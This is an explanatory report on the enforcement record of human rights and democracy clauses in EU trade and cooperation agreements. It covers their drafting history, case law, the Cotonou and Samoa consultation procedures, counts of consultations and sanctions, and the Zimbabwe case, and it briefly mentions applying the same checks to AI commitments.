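# Human rights and shared values clauses in trade agreements: their enforcement record and what it predicts for AI commitments

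## What values clauses are and what counts as enforcing one

A values clause is a treaty provision that commits the parties to human rights, democracy, the rule of law or labour standards. Such clauses are common in trade agreements, where a government that wants better access to a large market also promises to treat its own people in certain ways. The European Union has had a policy of including them since the 1990s, and the United States and Canada write human rights and labour provisions into their newer agreements. Politicians often prefer the phrase "shared values". *Safeguarding democracy, rights and the environment in international trade* (Davies, 2023), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, uses that phrase for human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

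### From a gap in treaty law to a standard clause

The EU clause grew out of a problem with aid under the Lomé Convention, an aid and trade agreement that the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, signed in 1975 with a large group of African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states. Its designers kept it free of political conditions. *Human Rights and the Lomé Convention* (Favilli, 2025) reports that Claude Cheysson, the Community's development commissioner, told ACP representatives that the aid fund was their money to spend on their own priorities. Within a few years, the governments of Uganda, Equatorial Guinea and the Central African Empire had committed notorious abuses, and the Community still had treaty obligations to all of them.

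In 1978 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the Community's executive, whether it would suspend aid to the Central African Empire (today the Central African Republic). The Commission's reply, quoted in *A Model Human Rights Clause for the EU's International Trade Agreements* (Bartels, 2014), cited *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine that a state may withdraw from a treaty when the circumstances behind it have changed fundamentally, but only if the change was unforeseeable. That November the British Foreign Secretary, David Owen, told MPs that the Lomé Convention did not give the Community "enough legal cover to take action to refuse aid" on human rights grounds (Hansard, 1978). The Community had already suspended aid to Uganda in June 1977, so ministers were looking for a legal basis for something they had begun to do without one.

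The ACP states resisted a human rights condition as a breach of their sovereignty and accused the Community of a neo-colonial mission. They could also exploit a split among the Community's members, since Britain and the Netherlands wanted an operative clause while France and West Germany preferred not to have one. Human rights were added to the convention's preamble in 1984 and to its main text in December 1989, but there was still no procedure for penalties. Favilli shows that the Commission nonetheless began cutting aid in 1990. When it cut aid to Sudan, the ACP Group passed a resolution condemning the move.

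The first operative clause came from a different negotiation, which produced the European Economic Community's *Framework Agreement for trade and economic cooperation* with Argentina, signed in April 1990. Under Article 1, titled "Democratic basis for cooperation", the whole agreement is "based on respect for the democratic principles and human rights" that inspire both sides' policies. Bartels points out that this wording does not oblige either side to respect those principles or rights. It records an assumption, apparently so that the Community could plead changed circumstances if the assumption failed. That was poor lawyering, because a change that the treaty mentions can hardly count as unforeseen. The agreement also had no provision for suspension.

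Agreements of 1992 with Brazil, the Andean Pact countries, the Baltic states and Albania went further, calling respect for human rights and democratic principles an "essential element" in what is known as the essential elements clause. The aim was probably to bring serious abuses under the treaty-law rule on material breach, which lets one side suspend or end a treaty when the other violates a provision essential to its purpose. The modern standard form adds a non-execution clause, which lets one party take "appropriate measures" when the other breaches an essential element. These can range from cutting aid to suspending the agreement. The wording of both clauses varies between treaties, which affects what a party may do.

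In 1995 this practice became general policy. The Commission made the case for it in a communication, and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, endorsed it on 29 May. From then on all new trade and cooperation agreements were to include the clause. That year's revision of the Lomé Convention added a suspension procedure, and Moberg, in *The Condition of Conditionality*, dates the EU's power to use it from 1 January 1996. The Cotonou Agreement, which replaced Lomé in 2000, kept that power. Bartels estimates that functioning clauses covered around 120 states by 2014.

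Some older EU agreements have no human rights clause. *Types of trade agreements and the human rights clause*, from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), lists the 1963 association agreement with Turkey, the 1990 customs union with Andorra and the 1993 agreement on the European Economic Area. For newer trade agreements, the clause is often in a separate political framework agreement, and a short linkage clause extends it to the trade deal, as with South Korea. Someone who searches only the trade text may wrongly conclude that no human rights clause applies.

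The 1995 communication also cautioned that measures should be proportionate to the offence, keep a dialogue going and not penalise the population for its government's behaviour (quoted in Karzi, *Trading for Human Rights*, a handbook on the EU clauses). A broad tariff increase is hard to reconcile with the last condition, since it would hurt exporters and their workers first.

### Three instruments

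Negotiated clauses of this kind are one of three instruments that tie trade to values, and public debate often runs the three together.

| Instrument | Who can act | What the target stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Essential elements and non-execution clauses in a negotiated agreement | Either party; on the EU side, the Council decides on suspension | Aid, cooperation or, at the limit, the agreement itself |
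| Conditions on unilateral preferences | The economy that grants the preferences, by its own decision | Some or all of its lower tariffs |
| Labour chapter in a trade agreement | A government that is party to the agreement | Its case in a formal dispute and, under some agreements, trade benefits |

Unilateral preferences are lower tariffs that a rich economy grants under its own law and can withdraw on its own. The EU has three such schemes for developing countries: the general one (GSP), a more generous one for states that implement a list of international conventions (GSP+), and Everything But Arms (EBA) for the least developed countries. The Commission can withdraw the concessions for serious and systematic violations of core human rights and labour conventions. In 2020 it withdrew some of Cambodia's concessions, as the European Ombudsman has noted. A beneficiary has little to bargain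 with because it gave no tariff cuts in return that it could withdraw.

A labour chapter sets out duties on workers' rights inside a trade agreement and often has its own dispute procedure. If a dispute goes to a panel, people outside the two governments decide whether a breach occurred. Under an essential elements clause, the politicians who would have to act on a breach usually also decide whether one occurred. The penalties in EU labour chapters were weak for a long time. Karzi writes that EU strategy has provided for trade sanctions as a last resort only since 2022, and the agreement with New Zealand reflects the change.

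### Six stages of enforcement

Between an abuse and a remedy lie several events, and a case can stop at any of them. Six are worth keeping apart:

1. Breach raised: a government, a parliament or a complainant alleges that a party has broken the commitment.
2. Consultations held: the parties meet formally about the allegation. The Cotonou Agreement required such talks, known as Article 96 consultations, before any appropriate measures, except in urgent cases.
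3. Breach found: whoever has the authority to decide, whether a council of ministers, a commission or a panel, concludes that the party broke the commitment.
4. Measure adopted: the other side takes a formal decision to withhold or suspend something.
5. Cost imposed: the target loses money, market access or something else it values.
6. Conduct changed: the behaviour behind the complaint stops or eases, and the pressure is a plausible reason.

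Cases do not always go through these stages in order. Urgent ones skip the talks, and a government may give way as soon as a partner raises the matter.

Suppose the army of a country called Tavora dissolves parliament and jails forty journalists. The EU invokes its human rights clause by opening consultations, and six months later the Council finds a breach and suspends 60 million euros of budget support. But Tavora has already received that year's payment, another lender makes up the next one, and its exports still enter the EU at the same tariffs. Two years later, the journalists are still in prison. Newspapers can correctly report that the EU invoked the clause and suspended aid, but not that it enforced the clause, because the breach has cost Tavora nothing.

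If the generals instead took fright during the consultations, freed the journalists and set a date for elections, the Council would never vote. The clause would not have been enforced, because nobody would have imposed a penalty, but the journalists would be out of prison. It therefore makes sense to reserve "enforced" for cases that reach the fifth stage, and to ask separately whether conduct changed.

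Officials also draw these distinctions, sometimes because it suits them. In March 2004 a complainant asked the European Ombudsman to investigate why the Commission had not moved to suspend the EU's 1996 cooperation agreement with Vietnam, whose first article made human rights an essential element. The Commission acknowledged that Vietnam restricted religion and expression and detained people for peacefully stating their opinions, but it declined to conclude that these abuses amounted to a material breach. It argued that suspension was a last resort that would end EU-funded programmes supporting reform, and that the EU was already holding a human rights dialogue with Hanoi twice a year. The complainant replied that the dialogue had improved nothing. In June 2005 the Ombudsman found the Commission's position reasonable, noting that the agreement contained no rule on when to suspend. Of the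 six stages, the EU had gone through raising concerns and holding talks but had not made a finding of breach, even though the facts were largely agreed.

Nobody outside the EU institutions could force them to act under these clauses. An applicant named Mugraby, who alleged that Lebanon had violated his rights, asked the EU courts to rule that the Commission and Council had to act under the association agreement with that country. He lost in 2011 and again on appeal in 2012. Bartels explains that the courts held that the non-execution clause creates a right to adopt appropriate measures but no duty to do so.

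### What a count of sanctions leaves out

The number of times a clause has been used to impose a penalty is useful to know, but it cannot settle whether the clause works. A threat that succeeds leaves no penalty to count, as in the second version of the Tavora story. A small total could therefore mean that the clause deters abuse, that talks resolve most disputes, or that governments ignore the clause. Zamfir (2019), in *Human rights in EU trade agreements*, reports that the EU had by then never activated the clause to suspend trade preferences under any of its trade agreements, and attributes this to a clear preference for constructive engagement. Reluctance to accept the consequences of acting would explain the record equally well. Telling these explanations apart requires counting serious breaches as well as responses, and Bartels writes that the EU has left the clause unused in many cases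 of clear abuse.

The cases that are counted are also unrepresentative. The EU has adopted "appropriate measures", usually a suspension of development aid, only after coups or a marked worsening of a political situation. A senior Commission official told Bartels privately that the EU institutions in effect regard the human rights clause as a political clause. Van Elsuwege and De Coninck of Ghent University note in a study for the Greens in the European Parliament that most of the cases arose under the Cotonou Agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific states. This record is weak evidence of how the EU would treat a richer trading partner that receives no aid and represses its unions year after year.

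Some sanctions were imposed without a clause. The Community suspended aid to Uganda in 1977 and to Sudan in 1990, although the convention had no suspension procedure. In 2011 the EU partially suspended its cooperation agreement with Syria, which had no human rights clause either. According to Karzi, the Council relied on United Nations positions and on a reference to the UN Charter in the agreement's preamble. If governments will act without a clause when they object strongly enough, some of the measures they take under one would have happened anyway. The clause may still have made those measures quicker or legally safer, which is roughly what Owen wanted in 1978.

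### The checks, in order

Someone who has to judge whether a clause has been enforced, or will be, can work through five checks.

The first check is the clause's text: whether it creates an obligation, who may respond to a breach, and what measures they may take. The second is use, meaning how often a party has raised a breach and how many of the six stages each case reached. The third is who had to agree to the response. In the EU, some decisions need a qualified majority in the Council, which is at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65% of the population. Others need unanimity, so a single government can sometimes block a measure that most of the others support. The fourth is the penalty, measured by what the target actually lost, since the announced figure may overstate it. The fifth, and the hardest to establish, is whether conduct changed and whether it would have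 changed without the pressure.

The same checks can be applied to promises about artificial intelligence (AI). States have begun to make such promises in international agreements. AI companies make voluntary safety pledges, which are public promises that no treaty or statute requires. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on which AI capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. These commitments are only a few years old, while the trade clauses have been used and neglected for more than three decades.

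## Reading the clause: what the text lets a party do

Most EU agreements split the human rights clause between two articles. The essential elements clause comes at or near the start, and the non-execution clause, which governs the response to a breach, often comes near the end. In the agreement with Serbia, they are Articles 2 and 133.

The opening article defines which rights the clause covers. The agreement with Egypt mentions only the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The agreement with Vietnam adds other human rights treaties, but only those that the parties have joined. The agreement with Serbia adds full cooperation with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Differences in the later article matter more, because it determines how quickly a party can respond and with what measures.

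### The Baltic and Bulgarian versions

Karzi compares the Community's 1992 agreement with Latvia to its 1993 agreement with Bulgaria. Their essential elements clauses are almost identical, but their non-execution clauses have little in common. Article 21 of the Latvian agreement let either side suspend all or part of the treaty "with immediate effect if a serious violation occurs of the essential provisions", without consulting anyone first. Lawyers call this the Baltic clause.

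Under the Bulgarian clause, a party that considers that the other has failed to meet an obligation may take appropriate measures. Except in cases of special urgency, it must first give the Joint Committee, which represents both sides, the information needed to examine the situation and look for an acceptable solution. It must then give priority to measures that "least disturb the functioning of the Agreement", notify the committee of them at once, and discuss them there if the other side asks.

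The Baltic clause looks tougher than the Bulgarian clause and is faster, but it requires a serious violation and allows only suspension. The Bulgarian clause covers any failure to fulfil an obligation and leaves the response open. In 1991 the Commission listed possible responses, from postponing a committee meeting or suspending high-level contacts to halting arms sales and imposing a trade embargo. A government that would never vote to suspend a treaty might agree to cancel a ministerial visit. But a cancelled visit may do the other government no harm, so a flexible clause can lead to many measures that do little to enforce the obligations.

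Most later agreements follow the Bulgarian model, though the 2016 agreement with Kosovo still provides for immediate suspension. Under the Bulgarian model, a party can skip the talks in cases of "special urgency", a term that agreements define differently. The EU's partnership agreement with Singapore applies it to any violation of an essential element, so a party can skip the talks over any human rights violation. The EU's agreement with Canada reserves it for exceptionally grave violations, such as a coup or crimes serious enough to endanger international peace.

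### Drafting faults

Bartels has long criticised the wording of these clauses. Like the Argentine clause before it, the "essential element" wording imposes no obligation that a party could violate. The non-execution clause mostly fixed this problem, but Bartels remarks that it is still unclear how a party can violate an essential element expressed as a noun, "respect".

Bartels accepts that the intention is clear enough for the clause to work despite the fault. The fault could still matter under a text like Bulgaria's, where the trigger is a failure to fulfil an obligation, because an accused government could reply that it had never undertaken one. Bartels's model clause would remove that argument by having the parties "undertake to comply" with their human rights obligations.

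Another complaint concerns the rule that a party must prefer the least disruptive measure. Drafters took it from safeguards clauses, which let a country restrict imports when a sudden surge is hurting its producers. Those restrictions are defensive, so it makes sense to keep them small. But a human rights sanction is meant to disrupt the agreement, which is why Bartels calls the condition "entirely counterintuitive" in *The EU's Approach to Social Standards and the TTIP*. A government can also cite the rule to defend a mild response, and a target that loses its tariff cuts can argue that reducing aid would have been enough.

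### Article 60 and the Portuguese case

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that sets out the general rules on making and ending treaties, underlies all these clauses. The Community probably had its rule on material breach in mind when it began to call human rights an essential element. Under that rule, a party commits a material breach if it violates an essential provision or repudiates the treaty without legal justification.

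Bartels doubts that the label was enough, since the early clauses imposed no obligation that a party could violate. They may have worked by accident under the rule on repudiation, on the theory that a government repudiates a treaty by acting against an assumption behind it.

Article 60 also leaves intact the treaty's own provisions on breach. According to Bartels, a non-execution clause therefore displaces Article 60, a point that most legal commentary on these clauses misses. If the treaty has a non-execution clause, the conditions in that clause govern. If it has only an essential elements clause, the parties fall back on Article 60, which allows suspension or termination but lists no milder options.

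The Community's 1994 cooperation agreement with India was one of those that stated no consequences for a violation. Its first article described respect for human rights and democratic principles as an essential element. Portugal, supported by Greece, asked the Court of Justice of the European Communities to annul the Council's decision concluding the agreement, and the court gave its judgment in *Portuguese Republic v Council of the European Union* (1996).

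Portugal accepted that the Community could pursue human rights as a general aim of its development policy. But it argued that calling them an essential element implied that the Community could take action over violations, which required a different legal basis and a unanimous Council. The Council, citing Article 60, answered that the wording allowed it to suspend the agreement if India committed grave abuses.

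The judges sided with the Council. They reasoned that the Community's treaty already required development policy to take account of human rights, and that adapting cooperation to that aim necessarily made cooperation subordinate to it. They added that a human rights clause may be "an important factor for the exercise of the right" to suspend or terminate a development agreement when the partner has violated human rights.

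The judgment secured the EU's power to put such clauses into development agreements, but it is of limited help in enforcing them. The Court of Justice called the clause a factor in exercising a right and did not define how grave a violation must be. Nobody in the case had accused India of any violation. The Mugraby rulings later confirmed that even a party with an express right to take measures has no duty to use it.

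### Deadlines under Cotonou and Samoa

The Cotonou Agreement contains an unusually detailed procedure, which the Council of the European Union's *Article 96* reproduces in full. The Samoa Agreement of 2023, which succeeded Cotonou, has a similar procedure in Article 101.

| Step | Cotonou, Article 96 | Samoa, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Before consultations | The parties exhaust political dialogue, with no time limit | One party notifies the other, and they have 60 days to find a solution |
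| Consultations | They begin within 30 days of the invitation and last at most 120 days | If 90 days of consultations bring no solution, the notifying party may act |
| Urgent route | Measures at once, for a "particularly serious and flagrant violation" that requires an immediate reaction | Measures at once, for exceptional cases of a particularly serious and flagrant violation |
| Limits on measures | Lawful, proportional and least disruptive, with suspension as a last resort | Lawful, proportionate and least disruptive, and they may include partial or full suspension |

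Under Cotonou, up to 150 days could pass between the invitation and the end of the talks. Samoa's periods also total 150 days if consultations open as soon as the first 60 days end. The more useful change is that notification under Samoa starts a time limit, whereas a government that did not want to act under Cotonou could stay in political dialogue indefinitely. On the urgent route, both agreements let the target request consultations after the measures have begun.

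Neither agreement obliges anyone to act when the time is up, but the complaining party "may" take measures. Cotonou does require that measures "shall be revoked" once the reasons for them have gone. The EU's record of using Article 96 shows how often it chose to impose measures.

The Samoa Agreement has applied provisionally since 1 January 2024 among the states that signed it. It can enter fully into force only after every EU member state and two thirds of the African, Caribbean and Pacific members ratify it, according to the European Parliament's *Samoa agreement ('post-Cotonou')*. States were still ratifying it in 2026, and the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records Bulgaria's ratification on 27 March of that year.

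### From the political agreement to the tariffs

A government can violate the clause in a political agreement and still keep its lower tariffs if nothing links that agreement to the trade deal. This link became important after 2009, when a policy that Bartels's *Assessment of the implementation of the human rights clause* calls the "Common Approach" made framework agreements the preferred place for the clause. The policy document was confidential, and by 2014 the Ombudsman was investigating a refusal to release it. AK Europa's *human rights and trade agreements* reports that Bartels does not mind where the clause is as long as it stays binding, and raised this as a point to secure in the negotiations with India.

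The trade agreement with Colombia and Peru, which Ecuador joined in 2017, has its own clause and so needs no link. Article 8 sends ordinary disputes exclusively to the agreement's dispute settlement procedure, but it allows any party to "immediately adopt appropriate measures" when another violates the essential elements. The accused government can ask for an urgent meeting within 15 days, but it cannot require the other party to wait for that meeting before acting.

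The EU's partnership and trade agreements with Singapore are the most clearly linked. The partnership agreement defines "appropriate measures" to include suspending obligations under specific agreements, and it names the free trade agreement as one of them. The free trade agreement also refers back to the partnership agreement.

With Vietnam, the link to the partnership agreement is in the free trade agreement. Article 17.18 lets a party take appropriate measures affecting trade if the other has committed a "material breach" of the partnership agreement. Karzi points out that the term echoes Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. The partnership agreement also permits measures for lesser failures after the Joint Committee has examined them, but only a material breach allows measures that affect tariffs.

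The New Zealand agreement sets a much higher threshold. The violation must be particularly serious and substantial, and it must be one "which threatens international peace and security so as to require an immediate reaction". Very little that a government does to its own citizens would qualify. The same article also allows measures against a party that materially defeats the object and purpose of the Paris Agreement on climate change. That ground does not require a threat to peace, so New Zealand could lose trade benefits more easily over its climate policy than over its treatment of prisoners.

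The EU's clause with Canada gives neither side a new power to leave their trade agreement, CETA, even though the European Parliament fought hard for a strong clause. The EU-Canada partnership agreement states that an exceptionally grave violation could be grounds for terminating CETA, but either side can already leave for any reason on 180 days' notice. The clause also provides no way to suspend part of CETA, and after termination the investment chapter would go on protecting existing investments for another 20 years.

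Bartels and Karzi both think Japan's trade agreement with the EU has no effective link to the EU-Japan partnership agreement. The partnership agreement allows a response under international law to violations that threaten peace and security, but it is legally separate from the parties' other agreements, and the trade agreement has no mechanism for appropriate measures.

The older trade agreements with African, Caribbean and Pacific states referred to Cotonou's provisions, which created a different problem when Cotonou expired. EPRS cites the 2008 agreement with the Caribbean states, which is explicitly based on Cotonou's essential elements. Article 50(6) of the Samoa Agreement redirects the old references on appropriate measures to Samoa's own procedure. The article covers only trade agreements from the Cotonou period, and Karzi concludes that any later agreement would need its own link.

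A few agreements have no clause, the best known being the unratified investment deal with China. Karzi also found none in the EU's timber agreements with countries such as Indonesia, Ghana and Honduras, including the most recent ones. A Commission staff review had nonetheless described these agreements as covering labour, social and human rights matters.

### One violation under three texts

Imagine a government that jails the leaders of the main opposition party six weeks before an election and bans the party. There has been no coup, and no other country is under threat. The EU wants to withdraw some of the tariff cuts it has granted.

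If the government had signed the Colombia and Peru text, the EU could act that day. It would have to conclude that the arrests violated democratic principles, an essential element, and choose a proportionate measure. It should also expect to explain why it raised tariffs when a less disruptive measure was available. The government could demand a meeting, but the tariffs would already have gone up.

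Under the Vietnam text, the argument would be about whether the arrests amounted to a material breach. The EU could argue that locking up the opposition destroys principles that the partnership agreement calls essential. The government could quote the Commission, which told the European Ombudsman in the case decided in 2005 that there had been no material breach of an earlier agreement with Vietnam. If the EU's view prevailed, the EU could act on the tariffs without first taking the matter to the Joint Committee. Otherwise it could respond only under the partnership agreement.

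In June 2023, 26 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to explain how it was using human rights clauses, after a human rights federation campaigned over the arrest of Vietnamese environmental defenders. Some of those arrested had been monitoring Vietnam's trade agreement with the EU, according to FIDH's *European Parliament members demand explanations on human rights clauses* (2023).

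Under the New Zealand text, the EU could not respond to the arrests by changing tariffs. The arrests might well be a particularly serious violation, but they would not threaten international peace and security, and the text requires both. The EU could condemn the arrests, but this would not affect exporters in the offending country.

### A checklist for reading a text

These questions apply to any values clause, and a weak answer to one of them can undo strong answers to the rest.

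1. Obligation: do the parties promise to respect human rights, or does the treaty only describe respect as a basis or essential element? Which declarations or conventions define the rights?
2. Trigger: is any violation enough, or must there be a material breach or a threat to international peace? Can the complaining party decide this for itself?
3. Procedure: must a party hold talks before it acts, how long can they last, and what counts as special urgency?
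4. Permitted measure: can a party choose among several responses, or only suspend or terminate? Must it prefer the least disruptive one?
5. Link to trade benefits: is the clause in the trade agreement, or does a working link reach it? Can a party withdraw some benefits without ending the whole agreement?

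## Counting the cases: consultations and suspensions under EU agreements

The EU has formally invoked its human rights clauses about two dozen times since 1996, almost always against African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states. Published totals range from 10 to 23 because the counts cover different years and differ on a few borderline cases.

### Reconciling the published counts

Moberg has the longest list, with 23 decisions to invoke the clause between 1996 and 2014. The decisions involve only 13 states, and Niger and Guinea-Bissau each appear three times.

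The first six cases fall under the Lomé Convention, Cotonou's predecessor. Five followed seizures of power in Niger (1996 and 1999), Guinea-Bissau (1999), the Comoros (1999) and Côte d'Ivoire (2000). The other concerned flawed democracy in Togo in 1998. The slow start may have been because the Council did not agree on how to vote on consultations until March 1999, when it replaced unanimity with a qualified majority. Three of the six cases date from that year.

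*Evaluation of Coordination and Coherence in the Application of Article 96* (Laakso, Kivimäki and Seppänen 2007), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, counts ten consultations under the Cotonou Agreement between 2000 and 2005, all of which are also on Moberg's list. It also reports that the Lomé procedure had already produced "some two dozen cases", about four times as many as Moberg found. Moberg's figure is more credible because he names each case.

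The count rises from ten to 23 if it includes the six Lomé cases, six consultations that began between 2007 and 2011, and a 2003 decision on Liberia. Liberia was already under measures that followed consultations in 2001. The Council used the urgent procedure to amend those measures so that EU money could support West African peacekeepers. Moberg counts this as a separate use of the clause, although it involved no new consultations and was meant to release funds.

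The political scientist Johanne Døhlie Saltnes leaves Liberia 2003 off her list, as Moberg notes, and includes a 2010 coup in Niger. The Council opened no new consultations after that coup, probably because talks with Niger from the year before were still under way. Both lists therefore total 23 cases. Moberg attributes 14 of his to undemocratic changes of regime, mostly coups, so the same coding would give Saltnes 15.

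For Cotonou alone, the most useful figure is 17 consultations from 2000 to 2015. This includes the ten in the evaluation, the six later ones on Moberg's list, and one with Burundi, whose government met the EU in December 2015. A European Parliament report of February 2024, which Karzi cites, gives a similar total, with about two dozen activations before 2014, including those under Lomé, and one since.

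### The cases

The table lists the evaluation's ten cases and two later ones.

| Country and year | Trigger | EU response | Return to normal relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 2000 | Flawed elections | Blocked 44.4 million euros and suspended direct budget aid | 2005 |
| Fiji, 2000 | Coup | Made new aid conditional on elections and a legitimate government | 2004 |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2001 | Coup (Laakso and colleagues) or flawed democracy (Moberg) | Extended the talks by three months, then took measures | 2002 |
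| Liberia, 2001 | Human rights abuses, undemocratic rule and corruption | Took measures, then amended them in 2003 | 2006 |
| Zimbabwe, 2001 | Political violence and pressure on courts and media | Withheld a five-year aid package and redirected other aid | Measures still in force in 2014 |
| Central African Republic, 2003 | Coup | Took appropriate measures | 2005 |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2003 | Coup | Supported a transition plan and increased aid | 2005 |
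| Togo, 2004 | Undemocratic rule and human rights abuses | Took appropriate measures | Measures still in force in 2006 |
| Guinea, 2004 | Undemocratic elections and gradual decline | Reduced financial support | Measures still in force in 2006 |
| Mauritania, 2005 | Coup | Took measures and increased aid for the transition | Measures still in force in 2006 |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2011 | Mutiny in 2010 | Resumed development cooperation in stages | 2015 |
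| Burundi, 2015 | Worsening abuses around elections | Suspended payments to the government | 2022 |

The other five consultations date from 2007 to 2009. Four of them, with Fiji, Mauritania, Guinea and Madagascar, followed unconstitutional seizures of power. The one with Niger began after its president altered the constitution and dissolved the constitutional court to stay in office.

Some of the triggers are open to dispute. Haiti's government objected that the EU had condemned a vote-counting method used in earlier elections, which foreign governments had praised as free and honest. According to *The Non-Execution Clause* (2002), the government also complained that the EU adopted sanctions only days after a newly elected president took office.

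A count of consultations overstates the number of penalties. All ten consultations up to 2005 ended in appropriate measures, but those measures were not always punishments. An invitation to Brussels gives a military government some recognition and a route back to normal relations. Laakso and colleagues found that EU officials increasingly saw consultations as a "window of opportunity", and that ACP governments had learned to use them to their own advantage. Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania sought consultations themselves and received more aid for their transitions.

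### How rare consultations are

The ACP group had about 79 members, so the 16 years from 2000 to 2015 contain 1,264 country-years (79 × 16). There were 17 consultations in that time, or 1.3 per hundred country-years, so an ACP state had about a one in 74 chance of facing consultations in an average year. The rate is approximate, partly because one of the 79 members, Cuba, never joined the agreement.

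The rate also fell over time, from 2.1 per hundred country-years between 2000 and 2005 to 0.9 between 2006 and 2015. If the Parliament was right that the EU activated the clause only once between 2014 and early 2024, the rate for that decade was a little over 0.1.

These figures do not show how likely the EU was to respond to an abuse, because they leave out the breaches it did not act on. Saltnes searched datasets on coups and elections for occasions when the EU could have invoked the clause but did not. Moberg reports that Saltnes found 17, including six coups. Together with the 23 cases Saltnes counted in which the EU did act, that makes 40 occasions, so the EU acted on a little over half of them. It acted on about 15 of the 21 coups.

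Even this probably makes the EU's record look better than it is, because data on elections and coups would miss a government that holds orderly elections but tortures its prisoners. Moberg tried to find such cases using the work of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights. Between 1996 and 2013 the committee sent lists of concerns to 41 ACP states, about three times as many as the EU called to consultations. But the committee sends these lists routinely when it reviews countries' reports, so receiving one is weak evidence of a grave violation.

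### What leads to consultations

Laakso and colleagues tried to find out how the countries that the EU called to consultations differed from the rest. They began with political data on 55 ACP states over six years, or 330 country-years. They then compared the ten consultation cases with one another and did field studies in Fiji, Zimbabwe, Guinea-Bissau and Guinea, where they interviewed officials, diplomats, opposition figures and civil society groups.

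The evaluators chose six indicators from Polity IV, a dataset that scores countries' political institutions. These included the level of democracy, the limits on a head of government's power and the freedom to take part in politics. The evaluators calculated how strongly each indicator correlated with the start of consultations, first using a country's score for the year and then the change in that score since the previous year. A correlation of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect one.

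The EU tended to tolerate governments that had long been repressive and to react when a country suddenly got worse. A country's absolute level on the six indicators mattered little. Ignoring signs, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.13 for level and from 0.09 to 0.36 for deterioration, where five of the six were highly significant.

The EU responded most consistently to coups. The evaluators found that every clear-cut coup in the period they studied led to consultations. They did not count long breakdowns of government, such as those in Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the EU would have struggled to find anyone to consult.

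The scoring method explains part of this result. The evaluators gave any country that had a coup the lowest possible democracy score. Since every coup led to consultations, the coups alone would have produced a correlation between decline and consultations.

The results without the coups are therefore more informative, but they are weaker. The correlation was 0.23 for growing autocracy and 0.14 for declining democracy. Consultations did not consistently follow worsening human rights. Polity data was available for only three of these cases (Haiti, Liberia and Zimbabwe). Zimbabwe alone was enough to make the EU's behaviour look inconsistent, because its score for freedom of participation had improved just before the EU acted and was above the ACP average.

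The indicators also capture human rights only indirectly. They measure political competition and limits on rulers, so a government could torture more detainees without its score changing much. The case record is better evidence on human rights. Moberg attributes only three of his 23 cases mainly to human rights violations, two in Liberia and one in Zimbabwe. *Can human rights conditionality reduce repression* also finds that in the ACP group the EU most often responds to violations of political rights, particularly coups.

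There are practical reasons for this. A coup has a date, and nobody can seriously deny that it happened. If the EU says nothing, other countries may take that as a decision not to act. The new rulers usually want recognition, which makes them more willing to negotiate. When conditions in a country worsen gradually, EU governments have to agree on when it breached the agreement.

The EU sometimes opens consultations long after the abuses begin. The Central African Republic, Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania all had poor records on democracy and human rights before their coups. The EU had condemned the abuses but had not invoked Article 96. When soldiers overthrew Guinea-Bissau's president in 2003, EU governments condemned the coup but did not regret his removal.

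### Why the EU holds back

In Hadewych Hazelzet's study of almost 500 cases of human rights violations between 1989 and 2000, summarised by Laakso and colleagues, the severity of the violations predicted sanctions better than the EU's trade, strategic or colonial ties did. This counts against critics' frequent suspicion that the EU protects trading partners and former colonies. Former British and French colonies were about as likely to face sanctions as countries that no European state had colonised, while former colonies of smaller member states faced them most often. But the sanctions on former French colonies were the mildest, so influence in Brussels may affect how severe sanctions are more than whether the EU imposes them.

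The expected result also affects whether the EU invokes Article 96. The Commission's development department told the evaluators that it did not want to do so where it saw little prospect of success. The European Parliament asked for consultations after human rights violations followed Ethiopia's elections, but the EU did not open them. Members of the Parliament also complained about inaction over Angola, Rwanda and Eritrea. In countries at war, the EU had often already stopped most of its aid, so it had little left to withhold.

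In *The EU's human rights policy is deficient*, Saltnes argues that the EU more often holds back because a sanction would conflict with another moral concern than because it is protecting its own interests. When Uganda passed a harsh law against gay and transgender people in 2014, the United States, Norway, the Netherlands and Denmark suspended aid. The EU kept paying and gave more support to civil society groups. It feared that Ugandan authorities would respond to a cut by making life worse for the people the law targeted, for instance by closing health clinics that served them.

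This account of the Uganda decision is plausible and fits the EU's stated policy of not punishing a population for its government's behaviour. However, almost any government that abuses people can threaten to treat them worse if donors act. Outsiders also find it hard to tell real concern for victims from a convenient excuse, because EU governments discuss these decisions in private. Saltnes herself criticises the EU for leaving the affected people out of the meetings where it decides how to respond.

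### Zimbabwe and the caution that followed

Zimbabwe is the longest case. In 2000 voters rejected the government's proposed constitution, and the government began seizing white-owned farms. The EU requested political talks in February 2001, but the two sides spent weeks arguing over the agenda. In October the Commission proposed moving to Article 96, writing that it was "hardly realistic to expect an early reversal of present policies". The Commission was in a hurry because Zimbabwe was due to hold a presidential election in 2002.

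The EU wanted access for election observers and foreign media. Zimbabwe let observers in but refused those from some EU countries, and the head of the mission, the former Swedish minister Pierre Schori, had to leave after a week. On 18 February 2002 the Council closed the consultations and adopted measures. The EU did not sign Zimbabwe's 2002 to 2007 package from the European Development Fund, the EU's main source of aid for ACP states. It moved other aid into social services and civil society groups, and humanitarian relief continued.

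The Council imposed the best-known sanctions under its separate foreign policy powers, not under the clause. It banned senior officials from travelling to the EU and froze their assets. The travel ban eventually covered 127 people. France still invited President Robert Mugabe to a summit in Paris because it did not want the dispute to damage its relations with the rest of Africa.

None of these measures affected ordinary trade. The EU bought 35% of Zimbabwe's exports in 2001 and deliberately excluded economic relations from the sanctions. Moberg found the measures still in force in 2014, 12 years after the Council adopted them.

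The experience made the EU more cautious. It opened no new consultations for the next 20 months, and the first two after that followed clear-cut coups, in the Central African Republic and Guinea-Bissau. When Laakso and colleagues asked EU officials how they decided whether to invoke Article 96, the officials often mentioned their frustration over Zimbabwe.

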